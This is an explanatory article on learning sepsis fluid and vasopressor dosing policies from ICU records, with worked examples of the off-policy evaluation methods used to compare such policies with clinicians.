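# Do learned treatment policies for sepsis outperform clinicians? The evidence and the off-policy evaluation behind it

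## Sepsis treatment as a sequence of recorded decisions

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure triggered by an infection. Doctors in intensive care units fight the infection with antibiotics. They also give intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure to keep the patient's blood circulating, and they adjust the doses of both many times during a stay. Since 2017, researchers have applied reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, to past patients' hospital records to learn dosing rules. Many report that such a rule would have saved more lives than the doctors did.

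Researchers obtained those figures without treating anyone by the rule. They used off-policy evaluation, a family of statistical methods that estimate how a rule would have performed from the records of patients whom doctors treated in some other way. The figures' credibility depends a good deal on what hospitals record and how researchers turn those records into a mathematical problem.

### Fluids, norepinephrine and vasopressin

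About 49 million people develop sepsis each year and about 13 million die of it or its consequences, according to *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international guidelines for adults. Septic shock is the severe form and carries a higher risk of death. The circulation fails, so blood pressure drops and the tissues get too little blood. One sign of this shortage is a rising level of lactate, which builds up when cells run short of oxygen.

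Intravenous fluid, usually a salt solution (a "crystalloid"), adds volume to the bloodstream, so the heart has more to pump. Too much fluid keeps patients on a ventilator longer, worsens their kidney function, and increases deaths. Vasopressors are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the vessels. Norepinephrine, which also has a mild effect on the heart, and vasopressin, a hormone, act through different receptors, so doctors can add vasopressin when norepinephrine alone no longer holds the pressure. Vasopressors also have side effects. Adding vasopressin probably leads to fewer cases of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) but possibly to more cases of fingers and toes starved of blood.

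The doctor has to choose a dose with little evidence for any particular one. The international guideline panel uses "recommend" for advice that should apply to nearly everyone and "suggest" for advice it is less sure of, and its advice on fluids is mostly suggestions. It suggests at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. The evidence for that volume is observational, since no trial has compared different starting volumes, and the European society's own fluid guideline has "up to" 30 instead. For patients who still have too little blood flow after that, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach. Four randomized trials with 3,320 patients had found the same mortality under both (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10).

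Vasopressors look a little better founded, at least at the start. The *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, issued jointly by the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) and its European counterpart, fully recommend an initial target of 65 millimetres of mercury for mean arterial pressure, the average pressure over a heartbeat. They also fully recommend norepinephrine ahead of dopamine, an older drug. They now only suggest norepinephrine ahead of vasopressin, a weaker endorsement than in the 2021 edition.

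It is less clear when to start a vasopressor. Prescott and colleagues suggest giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, but they grade the evidence as very low certainty. The multicentre CLOVERS trial found no difference in 90-day deaths between early and late vasopressors. Prescott and colleagues also suggest adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising. Across nine trials with 1,439 patients, the risk ratio for death was 0.89, with an interval that narrowly includes 1 (0.79 to 1.01).

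The panel does not recommend a norepinephrine dose at which to add vasopressin as the second drug. It reports that 85% of its members add vasopressin, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and that the middle half of them do so at doses between 0.2 and 0.5. It also cites a reinforcement learning study whose model would have started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20, while the clinicians in the records started it at 0.37. The panel calls the model's dosing "similar" to its own practice but bases no recommendation on it.

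When experts differ by a factor of two and a half, some of them are presumably wrong for some patients, so a rule could do better. Their disagreement also makes it possible to learn from records, because if every doctor did the same thing in the same situation, there would be no different treatments to compare.

### What hospitals write down

Researchers in this field mostly work with three public databases of American intensive care, of which MIMIC-III is the oldest still in wide use. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes 38,597 adults and 53,423 intensive care stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. Of all adult admissions, not only those for sepsis, 11.5% ended in death in the hospital. Nurses charted vital signs about once an hour, and the average admission has 4,579 charted observations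 and 380 laboratory results. The database also includes drug infusions, fluid balances, doctors' notes and dates of death. The hospital used two bedside software systems over the period, and they stored fluid intake, one of the two treatments the learned policies address, so differently that the compilers left it in separate tables.

MIMIC-IV continues the series at the same hospital. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes 73,181 intensive care stays from 2008 to 2019. PhysioNet, which distributes the data, has since extended the period to 2022. Each infusion now has a start time, an end time and a rate. The free text includes discharge summaries and radiology reports but no longer includes daily progress notes. The dataset records deaths only up to one year after a patient's last discharge.

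A rule learned on MIMIC-III and tested on MIMIC-IV may be tested on some of the patients it was learned from, because the two databases overlap from 2008 to 2012. The compilers gave every patient a new identifier, so nobody can match patients across the two. Johnson and colleagues therefore published a subset of MIMIC-III that contains only patients absent from MIMIC-IV.

The eICU database is broader than MIMIC but has more gaps. *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database* (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes 200,859 stays in 2014 and 2015 at 208 hospitals, all customers of a Philips service through which remote staff monitor intensive care patients. Sepsis is the largest group of diagnoses. The database omits free-text notes to protect privacy, and 56 of the hospitals have no data on drug infusions. Only about one hospital in six has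 infusion records for more than 60% of its stays, though some of the stays without records are of patients who needed no infusion. Staff recorded the data to care for patients, and Pollard and colleagues warn that inconsistencies that were harmless at the bedside can cause problems in an analysis.

None of the three databases has a column for why a doctor chose a dose. Sometimes a note or a measurement makes the reason clear, but often neither does. For instance, the 2026 guidelines allow vasopressors alongside the first fluids when a patient is in unstable shock, which doctors are told to judge by physical signs such as mottled skin, an ashen look or confusion. When a doctor acts on these signs, the dose is recorded, but the doctor may have mentioned the signs only in a note that the compilers later removed, if at all.

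### The decision problem

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) sets up the problem as much of the field does, using 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. It divides each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, a clinician assesses the patient's condition and chooses a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor. The condition then changes, partly because of the doses, and the next step begins. The outcome, survival or death, is known only at the end.

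In symbols, following the standard definitions that Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, collect:

- The state $s_t$ is the summary of the patient at time step $t$. Gottesman and colleagues start from 47 features, among them age, vital signs and laboratory results, and then sort patients with similar readings into several hundred groups, so that the state is simply the number of the group.
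- The action $a_t$ is the treatment over the next four hours. Fluid has five levels, none and then the four quartiles of the doses that doctors actually gave, and vasopressors have five levels on the same plan. Together they make a five-by-five grid of 25 possible actions.
- The reward $r_t$ is zero at every step but the last. There it is +100 if the patient lives and −100 if the patient dies (the study counts deaths within 90 days of admission).
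- The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Gottesman and colleagues use 0.95.
- A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A policy that always picks one action per state gives that action probability 1.

The value of a policy is the average total reward that patients would collect under it:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

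where $T$ is the patient's last time step. The subscript on the expectation matters more than anything else in the formula. It means that the average runs over the courses of illness that would occur if $\pi$ chose the treatments.

The grid treats vasopressors as one quantity, so it cannot represent the choice between giving more norepinephrine and starting vasopressin. It also divides doses at quartiles, so the top level covers everything from fairly high doses to extreme ones.

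Values are hard to read as they stand, but Gottesman and colleagues give a rough conversion. If a fraction $m$ of patients die and the average stay lasts $\bar{T}$ steps, then

$$V \approx \gamma^{\bar{T}}\,\bigl(100(1-m) - 100m\bigr)$$

Their patients had a mortality of 21% and an average stay of 13 steps, which gives a value of about 0.51 × 58, or 30. With the length of stay fixed, a change of one percentage point in mortality changes the value by about one point. But if the average stay fell from 13 steps to 10 and mortality stayed at 21%, the value would rise by five points to about 35. With a discount factor below 1, a higher value therefore does not necessarily mean more survivors.

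### One patient, three steps

In this example, a 58-year-old woman weighing 70 kilograms arrives in intensive care with pneumonia. The patient and numbers are invented, and her stay is unrealistically short. Levels run from 0 (none) to 4 (the top quartile).

| Time step | State, in part | What the doctors gave | Action (fluid, vasopressor) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hours 0–4) | Mean pressure 55, lactate 4.2 | 2.1 litres of fluid, no vasopressor | (4, 0) | 0 |
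| 1 (hours 4–8) | Mean pressure 59, lactate 3.6, needs more oxygen | 250 millilitres of fluid, moderate norepinephrine | (3, 2) | 0 |
| 2 (hours 8–12) | Mean pressure 67, lactate 2.1 | No fluid, a little norepinephrine | (0, 1) | +100 |

In the first four hours she gets the 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram that the guidelines recommend. Her blood pressure barely rises and her breathing worsens, perhaps because of the pneumonia or the fluid, so the doctors give her norepinephrine. By the third step she is better. She leaves the unit and is alive 90 days later, so her discounted total reward is 0.95² × 100, or about 90.

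Suppose a learned policy agrees with her doctors at step 0 but would choose (0, 3) at step 1, which means no further fluid but more norepinephrine. We can't tell from her record whether she would have done better. Her state at step 2 would have been different, and so would the sensible choice there, and the differences would continue through the rest of her stay. Real stays last 13 steps on average. The reward does little to show which step mattered, because it is given only once, at the end. Fluid in particular can cause harm long after it is given. A researcher can only look for other patients who were in much the same state at step 1 and whose doctors did choose (0, 3), and see what happened to them.

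### Better than clinicians, by estimate

If researchers could treat a large group of patients with the learned policy, they could estimate its value by averaging the patients' rewards. Yu and colleagues call learning from such data on-policy, because the data come from the policy in question. But a hospital cannot treat sepsis patients with an untested dosing rule, especially one that departs from what doctors do, without some prior evidence that the rule might be an improvement. For now, that evidence has to come from records of patients treated in other ways, which makes the evaluation off-policy.

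A claim that a learned policy is better than clinicians is therefore a claim about a difference,

$$\Delta = V^{\pi_e} - V^{\pi_b}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the learned policy and $\pi_b$ is the clinicians' policy, meaning the pattern of choices in the records. (It is a pattern and not a rule that anyone followed. It blends the habits of many doctors.) Both terms are estimates, but they are estimates of very different quality. For the clinicians it is enough to average the rewards of patients they really treated, which gives the 30 above with little uncertainty. For the learned policy there are no such patients, and the number has to come from reweighting the recorded ones or from a model of how they would have responded. Nearly everything in dispute concerns that first term.

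The estimate rests on three assumptions. First, the records must include every factor that influenced both the clinicians' choice of treatment and the patient's outcome, which no statistical test on the records can confirm. Second, for every kind of patient, clinicians must sometimes have given the treatment the learned policy would give (overlap), so $\pi_b(a \mid s) > 0$ wherever $\pi_e(a \mid s) > 0$. Third, the recorded state must include everything in the patient's history that helps predict what happens next, so that two patients in the same state who get the same dose have the same expected outcome, even if one has been on norepinephrine for a week and the other for an hour.

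## How off-policy evaluation estimates the value of an untried policy

Doctors give vasopressors mostly to the patients they are most worried about. Patients who got the drug therefore differ from those who did not, so comparing survival between the two groups is of little use for judging a new policy. Off-policy evaluation adjusts for this difference either by reweighting the recorded patients until the mix of treatments matches what the new policy would have chosen, or by predicting how patients would fare under each treatment. A problem with one decision per patient can illustrate both methods.

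### One hundred patients, one decision

Suppose a hospital has the records of 100 sepsis patients, half with mild sepsis and half with severe sepsis. Each patient either got a vasopressor or did not. The reward is 1 for a patient who lives and 0 for one who dies, so the value of a policy is the fraction of patients who survive under it.

| | Got a vasopressor | Of whom survived | Got none | Of whom survived |
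|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (50) | 10 | 9 (90%) | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| Severe (50) | 40 | 24 (60%) | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| All (100) | 50 | 33 (66%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |

The clinicians' value is 73 survivors out of 100, or 0.73. What would be the value of a policy that gives everyone a vasopressor?

Severe patients did better with the drug, and mild patients did equally well either way. The bottom row still shows lower survival with the drug (66%) than without it (80%), because 40 of the 50 treated patients had severe disease. A policy of treating everyone would treat as many mild patients as severe ones, so 66% is a misleading estimate of survival under that policy.

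Reweighting corrects the mix. Doctors treated 10 of the 50 mild patients, a probability of 0.2, so each treated mild patient has to stand for 1/0.2 = 5 patients. They treated severe patients with a probability of 0.8, so each of those stands for 1.25. Untreated patients get a weight of zero, because the policy would never have left them untreated. The estimate is

$$\frac{5 \times 9 + 1.25 \times 24}{100} = \frac{45 + 30}{100} = 0.75$$

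which is two points above the clinicians, although the raw figures pointed the other way.

Those two points depend heavily on the ten treated mild patients, who carry half of the total weight. If one more of them had died, the estimate would have fallen to 0.70. The effective sample size puts a number on this dependence:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{100^2}{10 \times 5^2 + 40 \times 1.25^2} = \frac{10000}{312.5} = 32$$

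So the estimate is roughly as precise as one from 32 patients whom doctors had treated according to the policy. Published effective sample sizes are not all comparable, because Gottesman and colleagues use the term for the number of patients with a non-zero weight, which here would be 50. Some researchers set a minimum, such as the 200 that a sepsis policy needed to be eligible for selection in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023).

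The prediction method needs no weights. Among treated patients, 90% of mild cases and 60% of severe cases survived. If everyone got the drug, expected survival would be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

The two routes give exactly the same estimate because, with two groups of patients and plain counts, they are the same calculation in a different order. Their estimates differ when there are too many kinds of patients to count and researchers have to approximate either the clinicians' probabilities or the outcomes.

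### Weights for a whole stay

A real stay is a sequence of decisions, and importance sampling extends the weights of 5 and 1.25 to such a sequence. Write $\tau$ for everything that happens in one stay, from the first state to the final outcome. Its probability under a policy $\pi$ is

$$P_{\pi}(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $p(s_0)$ is the chance that a patient arrives in state $s_0$, and $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the chance that the illness moves to state $s_{t+1}$ after treatment $a_t$. Both are facts about patients and their illness, and they stay the same whoever chooses the doses. When we divide the probability of a stay under the target policy by its probability under the clinicians' policy, they cancel:

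$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{P_{\pi_b}(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The weight is a product, over the time steps, of the target policy's probability for the recorded treatment divided by the clinicians' probability for it. The cancellation is the great attraction of the method, since nobody needs a model of how sepsis progresses. With $G(\tau)$ for the discounted total reward of a stay, the value of the target policy becomes an average over patients whom clinicians treated:

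$$V^{\pi_e} = \sum_{\tau} P_{\pi_e}(\tau)\, G(\tau) = \sum_{\tau} P_{\pi_b}(\tau)\, w(\tau)\, G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}\left[w(\tau)\, G(\tau)\right]$$

This is where the overlap assumption enters. If clinicians never produced a stay that the target policy would produce, there is nothing to reweight. The estimator itself is the average over the $n$ recorded patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i$$

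In the previous section's example, doctors gave a 58-year-old woman with pneumonia more fluid at step 1, where the learned policy would have given only norepinephrine. If the learned policy always picks one action, its probability for the treatment she received is zero. Her whole weight is then zero, so her survival does not affect the estimate.

To avoid discarding so many patients, researchers often "soften" the policy. They give its favoured action a probability such as 0.99 and divide the remaining 0.01 among all the other actions, as Tang and Wiens (2021) describe in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The result is then the value of the softened policy, which Tang and Wiens consider close enough to that of the original in most cases.

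Suppose the clinicians' probabilities for her three recorded treatments were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and the policy agrees with her doctors at steps 0 and 2. With 24 other actions to share the 0.01, her weight is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.4} \times \frac{0.01/24}{0.1} \times \frac{0.99}{0.3} \approx 0.03$$

Another patient's doctors made the policy's choice at all three steps, including one that clinicians make only one time in twenty. That patient's weight is 0.99/0.4 × 0.99/0.05 × 0.99/0.3, or about 162. After only three steps, this patient counts thousands of times as much as the previous one, and the imbalance tends to grow with each further step.

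If the estimated probabilities of the clinicians' treatment choices are right and overlap holds, importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true value if the data collection were repeated many times. Any single estimate can still be far off. Jiang and Li (2015) note in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the variance easily grows exponentially with the number of steps. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, unweighted estimators gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100.

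#### Two ways to tame the variance

Per-decision importance sampling uses the fact that a treatment on Thursday cannot affect a reward on Tuesday. It multiplies each reward only by the ratios up to that time:

$$\hat V_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{T_i} \gamma^{t}\, \rho^{i}_{0:t}\, r^{i}_t, \qquad \rho_{0:t} = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

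This estimator is still unbiased and usually less variable. But in the usual sepsis set-up the only reward comes at the last step, so the inner sum has a single non-zero term and the formula reduces to ordinary importance sampling. The refinement helps only when researchers add intermediate rewards, such as one for a falling lactate.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights where the ordinary version divides by the number of patients:

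$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the 100-patient example the weights add up to exactly 100, so the two versions agree, but chance can make them differ. Suppose doctors treat mild patients with a known probability of 0.2, but in this sample they happened to treat 14 of them, of whom 13 survived. Ordinary importance sampling gives (5 × 13 + 30)/100 = 0.95. The weights now add up to 120, so the weighted version gives 95/120, or 0.79. A weighted estimate always stays within the range of rewards observed in the patients.

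The weighted version has some bias. With a single patient, the weight cancels and the estimate is that patient's own reward, whichever policy we are evaluating, so it estimates the clinicians' value. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same pattern for a related estimator, whose expected value moves from the clinicians' value towards the target policy's as patients accumulate. The weighted version is consistent (its error vanishes with enough data), but in small samples it is biased towards finding no difference between the target policy and the clinicians.

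The two ideas combine into weighted per-decision importance sampling, which normalizes the weights separately at each time step:

$$\hat V_{\text{WPDIS}} = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, \frac{\sum_i \rho^{i}_{0:t}\, r^{i}_t}{\sum_i \rho^{i}_{0:t}}$$

Jiang and Li report that researchers consider this estimator the most practical in its family. Stays of different lengths create a small technical problem, because a patient who left after six steps has no ratio at step ten. One solution is to carry the last weight forward, as if every later ratio were 1, as *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) does.

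### Predicting what would have followed

The prediction approach also extends to sequences. It learns $Q^{\pi_e}(s,a)$, the expected future reward of a patient in state $s$ who gets treatment $a$ now and is treated according to the target policy from the next step on. In the 100-patient example, the values of $Q$ for treatment were 0.9 and 0.6.

Fitted Q-evaluation learns this function backwards from the outcomes. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced the method under that name. In terms of rewards, it works like this:

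1. List every recorded time step as a row with four entries: the state, the treatment, the reward and the next state.
2. Start with $Q_0 = 0$ everywhere.
3. For each row, compute a target: the reward plus the discounted value of the next state under the target policy, according to the current $Q$. If the stay ended there, the target is just the reward.

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma \sum_{a} \pi_e(a \mid s'_i)\, Q_{k-1}(s'_i, a)$$

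4. Fit a regression (a neural network, say) that predicts $y$ from the state and the treatment. Call the result $Q_k$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about as many times as a long stay has steps. Then average over the patients' first states:

$$\hat V_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a} \pi_e(a \mid s^{i}_0)\, Q_K(s^{i}_0, a)$$

In the first round, the regression learns only about the final time steps, where the reward is the patient's survival or death. In the second round it learns about the steps just before those, and so on back to admission. Suppose that after a few rounds the regression predicts a value of 70 for the woman's state at step 2 under the policy's treatment. The target for her step 1 is then 0.95 × 70, or 66.5. This is the target for the treatment she received, the extra fluid, not for the one the policy would have chosen.

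So her record is useful even though her doctors chose a different treatment from the policy's. Each row informs the estimate for its own state and treatment, and fitted Q-evaluation has low variance because it needs neither weights nor the clinicians' probabilities. But to estimate the value of the policy's choice at step 1, the regression still needs other patients in a similar state who got that treatment. If there are none, it still returns a number, extrapolated from less similar patients.

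Besides overlap and a complete state, the method needs a regression flexible enough to represent the true $Q$ without fitting noise. Otherwise the estimate is biased, and Jiang and Li note that this bias is generally hard to quantify from the data. They consider this reason enough to distrust estimates based purely on regression.

This approach, like weighting methods, also requires recorded rewards. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, consider rewards whose chance of being missing depends on their value, as when patients who feel worse skip a questionnaire. They fill the gaps with information from the patient's next state and then run the same backward recursion. They tested the method on simulated data and on sepsis records from MIMIC-III.

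Model-based evaluation builds a simulator. For patients in discrete groups, the researcher counts how often each treatment led from one group to another,

$$\hat p(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{\text{count}(s, a, s')}{\text{count}(s, a)}$$

estimates the average reward in the same way, and then runs imaginary patients through the simulator with the target policy choosing the doses. The average reward of the imaginary patients is the estimate. It varies little from one sample to the next, but the simulator has to be right about every transition, and small errors compound over a long stay.

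Gottesman and colleagues' model-based estimates of the learned policy's value ranged from around 50 to 70, compared with 30 for the clinicians. By their conversion from value to mortality, a value of 50 means that no patients die, and a value of 70 means that patients also leave in about half the usual time.

### Combining the two

A doubly robust estimator starts from the prediction and uses the weights to correct it. For a single decision,

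$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_i) + \rho_i\left(r_i - \hat Q(s_i, a_i)\right)\right]$$

where $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the target policy's choices, and $\rho_i$ is the weight. The bracket holds the predicted value for the patient, plus the weighted error of the prediction for the treatment the patient really got.

The 100 patients show what the name means. Suppose the researcher's outcome model ignores severity and predicts 0.66 for every treated patient. Used alone, it would put the value of treating everyone at 0.66. The correct weights reveal that it is too pessimistic about the mild patients and too optimistic about the severe ones. The correction is

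$$\frac{5 \times (9 - 6.6) + 1.25 \times (24 - 26.4)}{100} = 0.09$$

and the total is 0.75 again. Now suppose the outcome model is right, but the weights ignore severity, so every treated patient gets a weight of 2. Importance sampling with these weights gives 2 × 33/100 = 0.66. The doubly robust estimate stays at 0.75, because the model's errors average zero in both groups and it makes no difference how we weight them.

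If severity was not recorded, neither the model nor the weights can account for it. The doubly robust, importance sampling and model-based estimates are then all 0.66, which is wrong.

Recent papers tend to report several estimators side by side. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four (model-based, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and weighted doubly robust) to "triangulate" a policy's value, and *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) reports three. Disagreement between estimators is a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises treating agreement as a diagnostic because the estimators share assumptions.

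For a whole stay, Jiang and Li apply the same correction at every step, working backwards from the end:

$$\hat V^{(t)}_{\text{DR}} = \hat V(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma\, \hat V^{(t+1)}_{\text{DR}} - \hat Q(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio for step $t$ alone. Written out over all steps and averaged over patients, this is

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \hat V(s^{i}_0) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} \rho^{i}_{0:t}\left[r^{i}_t + \gamma \hat V(s^{i}_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s^{i}_t, a^{i}_t)\right]$$

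The first term is the estimate from fitted Q-evaluation or a simulator. The second is the weighted sum of all the surprises, meaning the differences between what the model expected at each step and what happened next. Thomas and Brunskill's weighted doubly robust estimator normalizes the weights at each step, just as weighted importance sampling does:

$$\hat V_{\text{WDR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \hat V(s^{i}_0) + \sum_{i}\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, \frac{\rho^{i}_{0:t}}{\sum_j \rho^{j}_{0:t}}\left[r^{i}_t + \gamma \hat V(s^{i}_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s^{i}_t, a^{i}_t)\right]$$

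This again trades a little bias for a large cut in variance.

"Doubly robust" is a statement about bias, and people sometimes read more into it. Even with a perfect $\hat Q$ the surprises are not zero, since two patients in the same state on the same dose can take different courses. The weights multiply that randomness. Jiang and Li proved that for some problems no unbiased estimator can escape it. Their case has a reward only at the end, no discounting, and a state that contains the patient's full history, which is not far from sepsis. There the variance per patient is at least

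$$\sum_{t=0}^{T+1} \mathbb{E}\left[\rho_{0:t-1}^2\, \text{Var}\left(V(s_t) \mid \text{history before } t\right)\right]$$

with $\rho_{0:-1} = 1$. The squared weights are part of the bound, so a better outcome model does not remove them. An estimator can do better only by accepting some bias or by assuming more about the disease.

To keep the estimate unbiased, researchers must also evaluate the policy on patients who were not used to learn it or to fit $\hat Q$, a condition that is easy to break. They usually split the patients into parts, learn the policy and fit $\hat Q$ on some, and evaluate on the rest. They then swap the parts and average the estimates.

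### The doctors' probabilities are estimates too

In most other uses of off-policy evaluation, a computer made the recorded decisions. A website that chooses which advertisement to show each visitor, for example, can store the probability of each choice. Thomas and Brunskill assume that these probabilities are known. Doctors don't record the probability that they would have chosen a different dose, so in medicine the denominator of every weight has to come from a model of the doctors' decisions.

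When patients fall into discrete groups, researchers can estimate the probability of a clinician's choice by counting, as in the example, where 10 of 50 mild patients gave a probability of 0.2. With continuous measurements, they train a classifier to predict the dose from the patient's state. *Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Li, Albert-Smet and Faisal, 2020) works with continuous doses and uses a generative neural network, because doctors' decisions may cluster around several different doses.

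The weights are sensitive to errors in the estimated treatment probabilities. Suppose a classifier smooths over the differences between patients and estimates that doctors treat mild patients with a probability of 0.3 (the truth is 0.2) and severe ones with 0.7 (the truth is 0.8). The weights become 3.33 and 1.43. The estimated value of treating everyone falls from 0.75 to 0.64 with ordinary importance sampling and to 0.71 with weighted importance sampling. Both are below the clinicians' 0.73, so an error that many people would call modest has reversed the conclusion. This example has only one step. Over 13 steps, a model that puts the probability of each recorded dose 10% too low makes the weight almost four times too large.

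The classifier needs to be well calibrated, meaning that when it gives a dose a probability of 20%, doctors chose that dose in about 20% of such cases. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that neural networks could be badly calibrated on a real medical dataset. A much simpler method, which finds the most similar patients and counts how often their doctors chose each treatment, was better calibrated and gave better value estimates.

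Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that probabilities estimated from the same data often give a smaller error than the true ones. In the earlier sample, where doctors treated 14 of 50 mild patients, the estimates were 0.95 and 0.79 with the true probability of 0.2. With the observed frequency of 14/50, each of those 14 patients gets a weight of 3.57 and the estimate is 0.76. The observed frequency corrects for the fact that doctors happened to treat more mild patients than usual.

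Researchers also limit how much one tiny probability can inflate a weight. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* mixes the classifier's output with 5% of a uniform choice among all treatments. On a grid of 25 treatments, this would keep every probability at 0.2% or more, so no single step could multiply a weight by more than 500. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* caps the ratios directly and repeats the analysis without the cap as a check. Such limits lower the variance but add bias, and the size of the bias depends on how far the policy departs from what the doctors did.

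### Bounds on a value

An estimate of 0.75 means little without an idea of how much it would have changed with a different 100 patients. The bootstrap, a standard statistical technique, answers this by treating the sample as if it were the whole population and drawing new samples from it:

1. Draw 100 patients at random from the 100, putting each one back after the draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all. For long stays, draw whole patients and never single time steps, because the steps of one stay depend on each other.
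2. Recompute everything on the new sample: the clinicians' probabilities, the weights, the value of the policy and the clinicians' own value.
3. Repeat this a thousand times or more and sort the results.
4. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is a 95% confidence interval. The value that 95% of the results exceed is a lower bound.

For the policy of treating everyone, the interval runs from a little above 0.6 to a little below 0.9. The interval for the difference from the clinicians is more useful. It is computed within each new sample, so chance variation in the sample affects both values, and it runs from roughly 0.08 worse to roughly 0.10 better. The two-point advantage could easily be chance. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, the interval for the difference would be about ten times narrower and would exclude zero.

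Bootstrap intervals are approximate. Some bounds come with a guarantee, but they are usually too wide to use. Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Li discuss, gives an interval whose width depends only on the number of patients and the range of possible results. Here a patient can contribute anything from 0 to 5, and the guaranteed interval is 0.75 plus or minus 0.68.

Jiang and Li also use the lower bound to choose a policy. They compute a bound for each candidate, pick the policy with the highest one, and keep the existing policy if no bound exceeds its value. This rule protects against chance variation in the sample but not against bias, because resampling the same records reproduces the same bias. An outcome model that makes the same error in every sample produces a narrow interval around the wrong value.

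### Which estimator does well when

Researchers test estimators on problems where they know the target policy's true value. They write a simulator, generate records under one policy, apply the estimators to the records, and compare the results with the true value. They find the true value by running the target policy in the simulator many times or, for a small problem, by exact calculation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a small problem, family support visits with five levels of family functioning, and applies seven estimators to the same records for sequences of 4 to 64 steps.

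In one of the comparisons that shaped current practice, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) found that their weighted doubly robust estimator had lower squared error than every importance sampling method they tried, often by a factor of ten or more. A model-based estimate did better than the doubly robust estimator when the model was accurate, but worse when the model could not represent the true problem, because its error then stopped shrinking however much data it had.

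The MAGIC estimator is a compromise that uses importance weights for the early part of a sequence and the model for the rest. It averages the estimates from several switching points, choosing the mixture with the smallest estimated error.

Three years later, Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019) published the largest of the older comparisons, *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. They ran 33 methods on eight simulated environments, from small grids to an Atari racing game, and found that no method was best overall. Below are their recommendations for four of the methods, with the share of experimental conditions in which each came within 10% of the best.

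| Method | When Voloshin and colleagues recommend it | Near the top |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q-evaluation | The model is badly wrong, for instance because the state leaves out information | 30.0% |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | Outcomes are random and the policies differ a lot | 23.7% |
| Ratios of state frequencies (see below) | Long sequences, similar policies | 19.0% |
| Weighted per-decision importance sampling | Short sequences, similar policies | 4.7% |

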